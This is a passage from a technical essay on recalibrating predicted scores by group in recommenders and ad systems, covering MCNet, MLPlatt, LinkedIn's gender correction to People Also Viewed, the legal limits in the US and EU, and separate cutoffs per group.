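Advertising platforms often find that predictions are too low for some countries, devices or sources of ads, which they call fields. Fitting a separate map for each field leaves little data for the small ones. Dai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MCNet*, instead train one calibrator that the fields share. It divides the scores into bins with equal numbers of cases and, within each bin, learns a curve

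t(s, c) = ∫₀ˢ h₁(u, c) du + h₂(c),

where c is the field. The first function, h₁, is a neural network whose output is always positive, so the curve can only rise. The second, h₂, moves the whole curve up or down for a particular field. During training, one penalty discourages drops in the curve where two bins meet, and another discourages differences in error between fields.

Information about groups does not always improve a recalibration map that engineers have to estimate. The researchers tested MCNet on click data from four countries served by the shopping site AliExpress, where the original model predicted only 77% of the clicks that occurred. The original model's average relative error by country was 16.1%, which MCNet reduced to 1.8% when it ignored the country but only to 9.6% when it used the country as an input. On Huawei's own data about purchases and other conversions, the error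 was lower with the group field (0.6%) than without it (1.0%).

The balance penalty had a modest effect. In the version that ignored the country, it reduced the spread of the ratio between predicted and actual clicks from 3.6 to 2.9 percentage points. Predictions were still about 3 to 6% too low in three of the four countries. The formula also gives small fields little protection. It compares

D_c = (1/N) Σ (tᵢ − Yᵢ), summed over the cases in field c,

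where N counts the cases in all fields. If scores are 0.01 too low for a field with 90% of the cases and 0.09 too low for one with the other 10%, D is −0.009 for both. The penalty is then zero, although the smaller field's error is nine times as large. Anyone who adapts this idea to groups of people should divide by the size of each group instead.

*MLPlatt* (Bajger, Dusek and colleagues, 2026) describes a different design, used by the shopping platform Allegro. The calibrator takes an item's ranking score and facts about the request, such as the device and search phrase, but nothing else about the item. A penalty on calibration curves that fall as the ranking score rises also helps keep items in their original order. The calibrator noticeably reordered 2.2% of lists without the penalty and none with it. Its average calibration error by device was 0.0021, compared with 0.0277 for ordinary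 Platt scaling.

MLPlatt could correct scores that are too low for a group of viewers, but not those that are too low for a group of recommended members. A recommended member's group is a property of the item being ranked, and members of group B regain their places in the ranking only if the order changes, which MLPlatt doesn't allow. Dai and colleagues acknowledge the same conflict when they list both preserving order and adapting to context among the properties of a good calibrator.

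### Why the correction need not cost accuracy

It may seem that changing scores to help one group must make them less accurate overall. The mathematics of squared error says otherwise. Write m for the true outcome rate among candidates with a given old score and group, and let t be any new score that depends only on those two facts. Then

E[(Y − t)²] = E[(Y − m)²] + E[(m − t)²].

There is no cross term because, among candidates with the same old score and group, m and t are constants and the average of Y is m. The choice of t affects only the last term, which is zero when t = m, so m has the lowest squared error of any score based on the old score and group. Keeping the old score means setting t = S, so switching to m cannot increase the error. The improvement is E[(m − S)²], the average squared gap between the old scores and the true rates.

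In the example, recalibrating each group's scores lowers the squared error from 0.220 to 0.215. A single correction for both groups, which turns 0.4 into 0.45 and 0.2 into 0.25, achieves half of that improvement but does not change the ranking or add acceptances. The other half comes from correcting each group separately, which changes who gets a place.

If a platform selects candidates using only their old scores and groups, the expected number of successes is the sum of m over those selected. Selecting the candidates with the highest m maximises this sum, so acceptances in the table never fall after the correction. This result assumes that every slot is worth the same and that a candidate's outcome does not depend on who else appears.

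Recalibration also removes an incentive to discriminate. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that anyone who can see both a miscalibrated score and a candidate's group has a reason to treat equally scored candidates differently.

The argument also assumes that the engineers know m and that the recorded outcome is what the platform wants to increase. Both assumptions can fail in practice.

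### When the correction does cost accuracy

In small groups, the estimate of m, the group's actual outcome rate at a given score, may be less accurate than the old score. Suppose the old score is off by b, and m is estimated from n independent cases. Replacing the old score with the estimate changes the squared error from b² to an average of σ² = m(1 − m)/n, the variance of the estimate. When m is near 0.5, correcting a gap of 0.1 reduces the expected squared error only if there are more than 25 cases at about that score, while correcting a gap of 0.02 requires more than 625. These numbers are higher when some records come from the same people.

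A partial correction can reduce the risk. *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) derives the best multiplier for an estimated gap, in work on how the effects of a treatment vary between groups:

γ = b² / (b² + σ²)

If the true gap is 0.1 and there are 100 cases with a rate near 0.5, γ is 0.8, so the correction for an estimated gap of 0.1 should be 0.08. But the formula uses the true gap b, which is unknown in practice, so γ has to be estimated too.

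Rafe (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, shows that shrinking corrections in this way can prevent harm but bring little improvement. The study used conformal prediction, which gives a set of likely answers instead of a probability, to predict the attitudes to AI of 4,591 Americans in 12 groups defined by race and education. With the strongest model, calibrating each group separately widened the gap in reliability between groups by 0.013. Pulling the groups' thresholds towards a common value avoided this widening but narrowed the original gap by only 0.001.

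Small groups also make recalibration harder to check, because chance inflates their measured calibration error. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (2026) raises this problem for comparisons between groups. An engineer who keeps adjusting the recalibration map until two groups' measured errors match may therefore be fitting noise.

Flexible maps are especially prone to this overfitting. Berta and colleagues found that general-purpose learning programs usually did worse as calibrators than methods designed for the task. One such program, CatBoost, improved when they limited it to small decision trees and kept its curve from falling. Recalibration also improves good models less. Manokhin and Grønhaug report that several of the strongest, including CatBoost used as the main model, seldom improved in log-loss after calibration. Engineers should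 therefore test the map on data they did not use to fit it, and keep the old scores if the error does not fall.

Flat stretches in the map can also lose information. If B members with scores from 0.35 to 0.45 all get 0.5, the system can no longer tell the better prospects among them from the worse. Berta and colleagues explain that a map avoids this loss if it gives every old score its own new score. The ECE does not measure this loss. In their experiments, binning did well on the ECE even though it often increased squared error.

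Liu's simulated advertising auction shows that the order lost through binning can outweigh the benefit of better calibration. Liu fitted a 15-bin map to clicks from the same day it was tested on, an unrealistic advantage. Bids based on the map still earned less than bids based on the original scores in all 24 combinations of model and test day. An isotonic map with the same advantage earned slightly more than the original scores in all 24, so its finer steps preserved enough of the order. Breaking ties by the old score restores the order within a group but not between groups, because old scores are not comparable across groups.

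Recalibration assumes that the recorded outcome measures what matters, which can be false however much data there is. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) describe a health programme whose algorithm predicted medical costs as a stand-in for need. Because Black patients had used less care in the past, they received the same scores as white patients who were less sick. Recalibrating the scores to match costs would not have fixed this. A similar problem arises when a platform is meant to create useful connections but records only clicks.

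Recalibrating each group's scores may not help if the aim is a different kind of fairness, such as equal error rates. In simulations with synthetic patient data, Roy and colleagues found that separate Platt scaling for each group improved calibration but narrowed the gap in error rates between groups in only 19 of 48 runs.

The fitting data must also resemble the candidates whose scores matter. Sato (2024), in *Calibrating the Predictions for Top-N Recommendations*, found that calibration maps fitted on all items could be badly wrong for the top-ranked items.

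### Scores that combine several predictions

When a platform ranks by a weighted sum of predictions, correcting each one separately does not guarantee that the sum is right. DiCiccio and colleagues show this with two outcomes, measured as amounts of engagement above or below average:

Y₁ = S₁ + S₂
Y₂ = S₂ + noise

The scores S₁ and S₂ are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, and the noise is unrelated to either. Each score is a calibrated prediction of its own outcome. For instance, S₂ averages zero among candidates with S₁ = 1, so their Y₁ averages 1.

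A system might then rank candidates by their total score, S₁ + S₂. The combined outcome is Y₁ + Y₂ = S₁ + 2S₂ + noise. Among candidates whose total score is s, S₁ and S₂ each average s/2, so the combined outcome averages s/2 + 2(s/2) = 1.5s rather than s. The total is miscalibrated because S₂ also contains information about the first outcome that S₁ misses.

This can disadvantage one group even when every separate prediction passes the test for parity. Suppose the equations describe group B, while in group A the first outcome is S₁ plus noise unrelated to S₂. Both scores are calibrated in both groups, but at a total score of 1, the combined outcome averages 1 in A and 1.5 in B. The total under-predicts for B's above-average candidates.

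The remedy that DiCiccio and colleagues propose is to correct each prediction using all the scores together:

S̃ₖ = E(Yₖ | S₁, …, S_K, G)

In group B, this gives S̃₁ = S₁ + S₂ and S̃₂ = S₂, so the corrected total is S₁ + 2S₂. Among candidates in the same group with identical old scores, the average combined outcome now equals the corrected total. The same is therefore true among all candidates in a group who share a corrected total.

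Multiplying B's old total by 1.5 would also calibrate it, but the predictions would be less accurate than with the joint correction. The mean squared error is 2 for the old total, 1.5 after multiplication and 1 after the joint correction. The joint correction can also change how members rank within a group. A B member with S₁ = 1 and S₂ = 0 has a higher old total than one with S₁ = 0 and S₂ = 0.8, but their corrected totals are 1 and 1.6.

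The joint correction also works for any set of weights. When X cut its weight for replies, a map fitted to the old total would have needed refitting, but jointly corrected predictions would not.

A kernel estimate would be difficult for X's feed because it would need enough cases with similar values on all fifteen scores at once. For small datasets, DiCiccio and colleagues suggest extending Platt scaling by fitting a logistic regression of each yes-or-no outcome on all the scores. With fifteen actions, that means 240 coefficients for each group. Berta and colleagues tested a similar method for choosing among several categories. It overfitted without a suitable penalty on its coefficients, but ranked first with one. A small group may still have too few examples of rare actions, such as blocking an author, to fit its own coefficients reliably.

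## Whether the correction may use group membership

Recalibrating each group separately requires knowing every candidate's group at scoring time. When the groups are genders or ethnicities, a company may lack that information or break the law by using it. LinkedIn had to decide whether to use gender to correct People Also Viewed, a panel of suggested profiles whose scores under-predicted for women. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues describe what the company tried, including the corrections that failed.

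### LinkedIn's conditions for using gender

When a model does badly for an ordinary category, such as one type of phone, engineers usually just add the category as a feature. LinkedIn doesn't let them do this with gender by default, because of privacy and because the model might use the information in ways nobody intended. They must first go through what the company calls a justifiability framework:

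1. Look for the cause of the gap.
2. Try to close it without demographic data, for example with more balanced training data, a larger model or a missing feature.
3. If that fails, use demographic data with the smallest intervention that works. LinkedIn prefers post-processing because people can see exactly what it does to a score.
4. Test the correction for side effects, and launch it for all members only if the benefits clearly outweigh the risks.

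The correction may bring a group's scores into line with its outcomes, but it must not raise the group's share of places as a goal in itself. LinkedIn pursues that goal through product design instead, for instance by alerting recruiters when a search returns few women. The reasoning is that a fair share depends on social and legal context, which the engineers who maintain a model often don't know and which can change after they build it.

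### The search for a cause

People Also Viewed appears next to a member's profile and is LinkedIn's second largest source of profile views, so a low score there reduces a member's exposure. Among recommended members with the same score, women formed more connections than men.

Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues first checked whether the training data included too few women. It did not. Excluding members of non-binary or unknown gender, women were nearly half of the recommended members and nearly half of the members whose profiles people were viewing. The researchers then looked for features with no good reason to be in the model, which LinkedIn's engineers must remove even if the model gets worse, and found none.

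To find where the errors were concentrated, they next computed the residual, Y − S, for every recommendation. Its average is zero where the scores are right and positive where they are too low. They then fitted a small decision tree that divided the data into eight cohorts with residuals as different as possible. The tree could split on any of the model's features and on gender, which the model did not use. Its top splits included the gender of the recommended member and that of the profile's owner, and residuals were generally higher for women. In the running example, such a tree would split first on group, because the average residual is 0 in A and 0.1 in B.

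This established that the errors differed by gender but did not explain why. One possible explanation is a difference in viewers, among whom the shares of men and women differed by 29 percentage points. The team set this aside because the model used no information about viewers, but a model that ignores viewers can't adjust for differences between them. If women appeared more often to viewers who send many invitations, they would form more connections at the same score without being better suggestions for any particular viewer. Comparing women and men within the same lists, as Korevaar and colleagues do, would separate the two explanations. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues report no such comparison for this product.

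### Corrections without gender

If women do better than their scores predict because the model lacks a relevant feature, adding that feature should close the gap. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues illustrate this with a causal diagram in which gender affects the outcome partly through a member's probability of getting clicks. Once the model includes that probability, gender no longer improves the prediction. In a real model, though, a new feature interacts with the existing ones and may widen the gap.

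The team gathered a large set of features that other LinkedIn models use. They tried the whole set, as well as subsets chosen by two automatic methods for finding the features most relevant to the gap. Quantile Prediction Drift (QPD) identifies features that contribute to differences between the groups' predictions, and causal effect decomposition estimates how much of gender's effect passes through each feature. The team also tried filling in missing feature values. For comparison, they tested several versions that did use gender.

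| Correction | Needs gender to score | Gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | No | 13.3% | 65.1 |
| Missing values filled with overall averages | No | 13.2% | 64.8 |
| All the new features | No | 13.1% | 66.8 |
| Features chosen by causal effect decomposition | No | 11.8% | 65.2 |
| Features chosen by QPD | No | 10.7% | 65.5 |
| Missing values filled with each gender's averages | Yes | 8.4% | 65.0 |
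| All the new features, plus gender | Yes | 4.6% | 66.8 |
| Gender as a feature | Yes | 2.8% | 65.0 |
| Recalibration by gender | Yes | 0% | 66.3 |

AUROC measures ranking accuracy as the percent chance that a recommendation with the outcome has a higher score than one without it, so guessing would give 50. The full set of new features improved accuracy the most but barely changed the gap, so a more accurate model is not necessarily fairer. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues say QPD did not reduce the gap at all, which is too harsh, since it removed about a fifth of it.

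Adding gender as a feature nearly closed the gap, but LinkedIn ruled this out and included it only as a benchmark. A model with gender as an input can combine it with every other feature, whereas a recalibration map is one curve per gender that anyone can plot. LinkedIn chose recalibration, using the kernel method of DiCiccio and colleagues. Because this method largely preserves the order within each gender, most of the 1.2-point gain in AUROC must come from better comparisons between women and men. The live test is better evidence than the gap of exactly zero after recalibration, since a flexible map can always match the data used to fit it.

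### The live test

LinkedIn showed some viewers the old ranking and others the recalibrated one. With the recalibrated ranking, the gap between women and men shrank, and total profile actions, such as clicks on a suggested profile, rose by a statistically significant 2%. LinkedIn measures the product's success mainly by these actions, so the correction also served the company's goal, as we would expect from the argument about squared error.

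Women would appear more often, which could expose them to more unwanted messages or harassment, so the team compared how members responded in the two versions.

| Response | Old ranking | Recalibrated | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women: invitations accepted | 20.3% | 23.4% | +15% |
| Women: messages answered | 31.3% | 30.6% | −2% |
| Women: reports per million | 47 | 46 | −2% |
| Men: invitations accepted | 21.9% | 25.1% | +15% |
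| Men: messages answered | 31.1% | 30.1% | −3% |
| Men: reports per million | 83 | 92 | +12% |

Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues conclude from the women's figures that the correction had no harmful side effects. They accept the small fall in replies because acceptances rose and reports fell.

The men's figures, which the paper gives only in an appendix, make the result harder to interpret. Recalibration adds women to the lists but largely preserves their order relative to each other, so the added women should be weaker prospects than the women already listed. If nothing else changed, women's average acceptance rate would fall slightly, while men's would rise because the weakest men drop out. But both rates rose by about 15%. Something besides the balance between women and men seems to have changed, and the paper does not explain what. The rise in acceptances is therefore weak evidence that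 women's scores are now right.

The increase in reports by men also deserves more attention than it got. Across all members, reports rose from 70 to 76 per million. Events this rare vary a lot by chance, and the paper gives no margins of error for these rates, so the rise and the 2% fall among women may both be noise.

The test's design adds further doubt. LinkedIn divided the viewers, not the recommended members, between the two versions, so the same woman could be ranked by her corrected score for some viewers and by her old score for others. Invitations from one group of viewers might then affect how she responded to invitations from the other. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues acknowledge this interference and call the response rates a reasonable heuristic.

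The LinkedIn case also covers only one product and two genders, and the company evaluated its own work. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), an outside test of similar tools, had much less success. It applied six post-hoc corrections to an early warning system for students, using 42,138 held-out records. No correction helped consistently, and improvements for one group came with new gaps for another. The study assumed a vendor controlled the model, so the schools could adjust only its output. LinkedIn owns its model and could search for causes and run live experiments, which may explain some of the difference.

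### Group data in training, in scoring or nowhere

LinkedIn's team drew on a broader comparison by Hsu and colleagues, who arranged corrections by how much group data they need. Some need none, while others need a small set labelled by group for tuning, which a company might get from volunteers. Others also use group membership to train the model, and the most demanding need it for every new case. Hsu and colleagues tested nearly 400 variations on ten datasets, using both neural networks and XGBoost, a program that combines many decision trees. They judged each method by the calibration error of the worst-calibrated group.

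For each level of group data, the table shows in how many of the ten datasets the best method at that level beat every method that needed less group data.

| Group data needed for | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning, training and scoring | 7 | 8 |
| Tuning and training | 3 | 7 |
| Tuning only | 7 | 1 |

Knowing the group at scoring time helped in most datasets. In the others (three with XGBoost and two with neural networks), a method that needed less information did at least as well. Companies therefore have good reason to try the less intrusive methods first, as LinkedIn's framework requires.

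Methods that used no group data, including ordinary recalibration with one map for everyone, seldom did better than tuning the model for accuracy. Multicalibration did not consistently do better either. Hsu and colleagues suggest that a single map mostly improves scores for the largest group, which rarely has the worst errors.

The methods in the middle rows direct the correction towards the worst-off group. Group-robust training, which Hsu and colleagues developed, minimises

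prediction loss + γ · max_g (calibration error in group g),

where γ sets how much the second term matters. Because of the maximum, the model gains only by improving whichever group currently has the largest error. A related method, the group-robust calibrator, leaves the model alone and fits a single recalibration map with the same kind of objective. Neither needs anyone's group once it is in use.

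The calibrator can't separate A and B members who have the same score, though, which is a serious weakness in a recommender and one the benchmark doesn't measure. In the earlier example, with true rates of 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B and nine A members for every B member, an ordinary map would give everyone 0.41, which is 0.09 too low for B. A group-robust map would give everyone 0.45, which is 0.05 too high for A and 0.05 too low for B. This nearly halves the worst group's error, but A and B members are still tied, so no B member gains a place. Group-robust training can change the order, but only to the extent that the other features carry information about the group.

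Among the methods that need group membership at scoring, adding it as a feature most often performed best. With XGBoost, it beat separate recalibration in five of the seven datasets where group data at scoring helped. At LinkedIn, recalibration did better, leaving no gap, while adding the feature left a gap of 2.8%. One likely reason is the amount of data. Hsu and colleagues fitted a separate isotonic map for each group on a fifth of each dataset, and some datasets were small, whereas LinkedIn had a great many recommendations for each gender.

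None of the ten datasets came from a recommender. Hsu and Basu wrote both papers, so the benchmark and the LinkedIn case are not independent evidence. Still, the benchmark covers many more methods and groups than one product could.

### Missing, inferred and noisy labels

Most platforms don't know every member's group. In 2021, LinkedIn began a programme in the United States called Self-ID, which invites members to state their gender, race, disability and other characteristics. More than 10 million have shared some of this information, but LinkedIn still lacks it for many members.

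A correction that uses group membership also needs a rule for people whose group the platform doesn't know. Suppose half of these unlabelled members are from A and half from B, and all of them score 0.4. Their true rate is then 0.45, so leaving their scores alone under-predicts for them on average. The platform could instead treat them as a third group and raise their scores to 0.45. But an A member would then score 0.45 by withholding their group and 0.4 by disclosing it, while a B member would score higher by disclosing it. If members responded to these incentives, a larger share of the unlabelled members would come from A, and their true rate would fall towards 0.4.

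A company could also infer gender from names or photographs, but the errors in such labels are not random. They are more common for people whose names both sexes use, and a system that recognises only two genders will mislabel every non-binary member.

Random errors are easier to handle, and some companies add them on purpose. With differential privacy, a system changes labels at random so that no single record reliably reveals a person's group. Say that it flips each label with probability p, and that A and B have equal numbers of candidates at a given score. The gap in outcome rates between the labelled groups is then

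observed gap = (1 − 2p) · true gap.

With p = 0.1 and true rates of 0.4 and 0.5, the observed rates are 0.41 and 0.49. Dividing the observed gap of 0.08 by 0.8 recovers the true gap of 0.10. The noise makes the corrected estimate less precise but does not bias it, so an analyst can measure under-prediction without knowing anyone's group for certain. LinkedIn also built its measurement system so that a model's owners can see the fairness results without seeing the labels.

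Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues refuse to use noisy group labels for the correction itself, because they would knowingly give some members wrong scores and therefore opportunities those members had not earned. In the example, one in ten members of group A would have their scores corrected with group B's map.

This objection applies even though correcting with noisy labels improves average accuracy. If the platform fits its maps to the noisy labels, members labelled A score 0.41 and members labelled B score 0.49. The average squared distance from the true rates is then 0.0009, compared with 0.005 without correction, a reduction of more than four fifths. But the company would now be adding random errors of its own to particular people's scores, whereas before the correction every error came from the model. Whether that is worse than leaving a whole group's scores too low is a moral question.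 LinkedIn's answer protects individuals from arbitrary treatment, but it requires everyone's real label.

Someone also has to decide which groups to correct for. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues note that the possible groupings are unlimited and that their definitions differ by region and change over time. The correction to People Also Viewed covered binary gender, so under-prediction for other groups, such as disabled members, could have gone unnoticed.

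### Is it equal treatment?

If a platform corrects scores by gender, two members with the same job, connections and activity can get different scores because one is a woman. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues call this seemingly unequal treatment an "apparent paradox". In their view, people are treated equally when a score means the same thing for every group, and before the correction a score of 0.4 meant different things for men and women.

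Philosophers have made similar arguments. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that miscalibration reliably leads to unjustified differences in treatment. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) makes a narrower claim. It describes a recommender whose miscalibrated scores discriminate because they leave one group worse off in expectation than a comparable group, but it finds no discrimination in a second case, where miscalibrated scores leave no group worse off. People Also Viewed resembles the first case, since women lost places to men with poorer prospects.

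Risk scores that ignore group membership can overestimate risk for some groups and underestimate it for others. According to *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), when a diabetes score ignored race, an estimated risk of 1% corresponded to a true rate of about 0.5% for white people and 1.6% for Asian people. Doctors who relied on that score would screen too many white patients and too few Asian patients. In criminal justice, risk tools that ignore gender tend to overestimate the chance that women will reoffend, which can keep low-risk women in jail.

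*Designing Equitable Algorithms* also gives a strong reason for caution: using race in a model may reinforce the belief that racial groups differ by nature, and this harm could outweigh the gain in accuracy. Individual members could also object that they did nothing to earn the change, since a woman's score rises because of what other women did, and a man loses a place to her because of what other men did. The old score was also based on other people's behaviour, as every statistical prediction is, but it linked members to those people through job titles and activity, which they can change more easily than their gender.

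Opponents of using group membership want people with the same features to get the same score, while supporters want people with the same score to have the same prospects. No score can satisfy both when women and men with identical features have different outcome rates. Recalibration meets the second aim by giving those women and men different scores.

Defenders of a correction that uses group membership can fairly distinguish it from favouritism only if they apply it in both directions. InstaJobs, the LinkedIn notification system that Roth and colleagues tested, under-predicted for men. Recalibrating its scores would have sent men more notifications relative to women, and LinkedIn's principle would require that correction as much as it required the one for women.

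### The law in the United States

American employment law comes closest to banning the correction outright. In 1991 Congress moved to end "race norming", in which testers scored candidates relative to others of their own race. Section 106 of that year's Civil Rights Act, as it stands in the U.S. Code (2011), bars employers from adjusting the scores of "employment related tests", using different cutoffs for them or otherwise altering their results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Switching from recalibration to separate cutoffs would not avoid the ban. An earlier version of *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (DiCiccio et al., 2022) notes that the two methods are equivalent.

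The ban covers the selection or referral of candidates for jobs and promotions, so on its face it does not apply to a panel that suggests people to connect with. It is much more likely to apply to a tool that ranks candidates for recruiters, but that would depend on whether a score computed from someone's profile is a "test", which the statute does not define, and on whether the platform counts as an employer or employment agency.

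Some psychologists have read the ban more narrowly. Portland State University's *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, a set of course notes on a 1994 article by Sackett and Wilk, describes section 106 as aimed at adjustments made solely to eliminate differences in selection rates. On this reading, an employer may consider group membership if doing so makes predictions more accurate without increasing those differences. Recalibration might qualify, but the ban's wording has no exception for accuracy. The next subsection of the statute also makes it unlawful for sex or race to be a motivating factor in an employment practice. A company that recalibrates hiring scores by sex therefore takes a considerable legal risk.

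Leaving a score uncorrected may also be unlawful, because disparate impact law can make an employer liable for a neutral practice that disadvantages one group without a good business reason. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority. By October 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission was close to withdrawing its decades-old guidelines on the subject, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the commission, emphasises in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the underlying statute is still in force, and argues that it covers AI hiring tools.

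Corrections that never use group membership in scoring are legally safer, but not entirely safe. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that looking for a model with less disparate impact is not affirmative action, and that the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious college admissions does not forbid it. That ruling rested on the Equal Protection Clause, which doesn't directly bind private companies. But an opponent could still claim that a company chose neutral features to favour one group. In a related case about four selective middle schools in Maryland, the Supreme Court will decide whether a group that claims a race-neutral policy targeted it must show that the policy harmed it disproportionately (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*). If the Court doesn't require this, corrections that work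 through proxies may become easier to challenge, at least in public institutions.

### The law in the European Union

In the European Union, the first obstacle is data protection law. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids organisations to process "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not gender. LinkedIn's correction by gender would therefore need only an ordinary legal basis, while the same correction by ethnicity would need an exception to Article 9.

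Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, replaced it with Article 4a, which also covers other AI systems and the organisations that use them. The processing must be "strictly necessary" to detect and correct certain kinds of bias. A company must show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough, and it must protect the special-category data and not pass it on. Article 4a doesn't oblige anyone outside the high-risk category to look for bias. A tool that ranks job applicants is likely to be high-risk, but a panel of suggested contacts probably is not. The duties for high-risk employment systems will apply only from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI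 has been published* (2026).

Trying other corrections first, as LinkedIn does, would help a company show that it needs the data. It is harder to satisfy the duty to delete special-category data once the bias has been corrected or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. Group-robust training fits this rule well because the group labels are no longer necessary after training, but a recalibration map needs them for every new score. A company using such a map would have to argue that the correction is never finished, and Article 4a does not make clear whether that argument would succeed. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) criticises the earlier version of these conditions as vague and warns that leaving providers to interpret them could weaken data protection.

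Even where the law lets a company process data on group membership, it may still forbid scoring people differently by group. A court might treat group recalibration as positive action, meaning special measures for a disadvantaged group, which the EU's Court of Justice allows only within strict limits. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024) argues that this label often doesn't fit, because it assumes that the original data and model were neutral. The argument fits recalibration well, since an under-predicting score was wrong about the group before anyone intervened. A company would have a much weaker defence if it raised the group's scores beyond the group's actual outcome rate to give it a larger share of places.

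## Setting a separate cutoff for each group

Some systems use a score only to make a yes-or-no decision. InstaJobs, the LinkedIn notification system, predicted whether a member would apply for a job and whether a recruiter would then respond. Roth and colleagues explain that it combined the two predictions into one score and notified every member whose score was above a threshold. The early stages of a recommender do something similar when they discard all candidates below a certain score. For decisions like these, engineers can leave the scores unchanged and give each group its own cutoff.

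### The candidates who only just pass

If a score under-predicts for group B, a single cutoff demands more of B's members than of A's. The evidence is in the **marginal outcome**, which is the outcome rate of candidates who only just pass. For a cutoff t and group g, it is

P(Y = 1 | S = t, G = g).

DiCiccio and colleagues call a selection rule fair at the margin if members right at the cutoff succeed at the same rate in every group. If that rate is higher in group B than in group A, the platform could replace some A members who barely pass with B members who barely fail, and get more successes from the same number of places.

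Comparing the average outcomes of everyone selected requires no scores, but those averages also depend on how far above the cutoff each group's candidates lie, a problem known as infra-marginality. Suppose the scores are exactly right for both groups, and a platform notifies everyone who scores at least 0.3.

| Group | Notified members scoring 0.3 | Notified members scoring 0.8 | Average outcome | Marginal outcome |
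|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| B | 20 | 80 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

An auditor who saw only the averages would conclude that the platform holds B to a higher standard. If the platform responded by lowering B's cutoff to 0.2, it would notify B members with a 20% chance of success while rejecting A members with a 29% chance.

Comparing selection rates as well as outcomes doesn't always show which group is treated more harshly. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) describes two imaginary police forces that search drivers when the chance of finding contraband is above a cutoff. Both search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. One force uses cutoffs of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue, making it harsher on red drivers. The other uses 30% for red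 and 25% for blue, making it harsher on blue drivers. The two forces still have the same search and success rates because the second force's blue drivers vary more in risk, which makes those carrying contraband easier to pick out.

Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, prove that the two comparisons together are reliable if the share of candidates who belong to a given group only rises or only falls as the chance of success rises. One group is then stronger than the other throughout the range. Suppose B has both a lower selection rate and a higher success rate among those selected. A common cutoff would have given B a higher selection rate if it were the stronger group, and a lower success rate if it were the weaker one, so B's cutoff must be higher in either case. The condition held approximately in data on lending, law school admissions, bail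 and police searches, but it fails for the second police force above. An outside auditor may have to rely on this condition, but engineers who have the scores can look directly at candidates near the cutoff.

DiCiccio and colleagues estimate the marginal outcome with the same kernel method, but include only cases at or above the cutoff because rejected candidates usually have no recorded outcomes. Averaging only on that side makes the estimate somewhat too high when outcomes improve with the score. With a bandwidth of 0.05 and evenly spread scores, the weighted cases lie about 0.04 above the cutoff on average. The error cancels when the groups being compared have similar scores near the cutoff. Otherwise, it brings back a little of the infra-marginality the method is meant to avoid. A smaller bandwidth reduces the error but requires more data.

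### Why two cutoffs can equal one corrected score

Separate cutoffs look like a different policy from recalibration, but for a single decision they can select exactly the same people. Write m_g(s) for the true outcome rate of group g at score s, which is also the group's ideal recalibration map. Suppose that it is continuous and always rises with the score, and let t_g be the raw score at which it equals c. Then

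m_g(s) ≥ c exactly when s ≥ t_g.

The left side applies one cutoff, c, to everyone's corrected score, and the right side applies each group's own cutoff to the raw scores. Conversely, if m_A(t_A) = m_B(t_B), the two raw cutoffs are equivalent to one cutoff on the corrected scores, set at that shared outcome rate. So equalising marginal outcomes has the same effect as recalibrating each group and then applying one cutoff to everyone.

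In the running example with 1,500 slots, the platform can use a cutoff of 0.25 on the corrected scores, or cutoffs of 0.3 for group A and 0.1 for group B on the raw scores.

| Group | Raw score | Corrected score | Corrected score at least 0.25? | Raw score at or above the group's cutoff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.4 | Yes | Yes |
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 | No | No |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
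| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |

Because there are so few score levels, many other raw cutoffs would work equally well, and the marginal outcomes can't match exactly. A's weakest selected members have a rate of 0.4, while B's have 0.3. The rule is still the best available because the rejected candidates are A members with a rate of 0.2, which is lower than the rate of anyone selected.

DiCiccio and colleagues acknowledge that separate cutoffs may seem unfair, and respond by pointing to this equivalence. Anyone who accepts group recalibration for a yes-or-no decision therefore can't consistently reject separate cutoffs that equalise marginal outcomes. As noted earlier, American law on employment tests forbids both group recalibration and separate cutoffs.

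The equivalence can fail if a group's outcome rate falls as its scores rise. Suppose B also had members who scored 0.3 but accepted only 20% of invitations. A corrected cutoff of 0.25 would admit B members with raw scores of 0.2 and 0.4 but reject those at 0.3, which no single raw cutoff can do. Other dips are harmless as long as no score above the raw cutoff has a lower outcome rate than the score at the cutoff, and no score below it has a higher one. But platforms rarely have outcomes for people below the cutoff, so they may have to select some of those people at random to check this.

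The equivalence also holds only for that one decision. Separate cutoffs don't correct scores that enter a weighted sum or an auction bid, or that a recruiter reads as probabilities. If InstaJobs had also used its scores to rank job candidates, new notification thresholds would have left the ranking wrong.

### Choosing the new cutoffs

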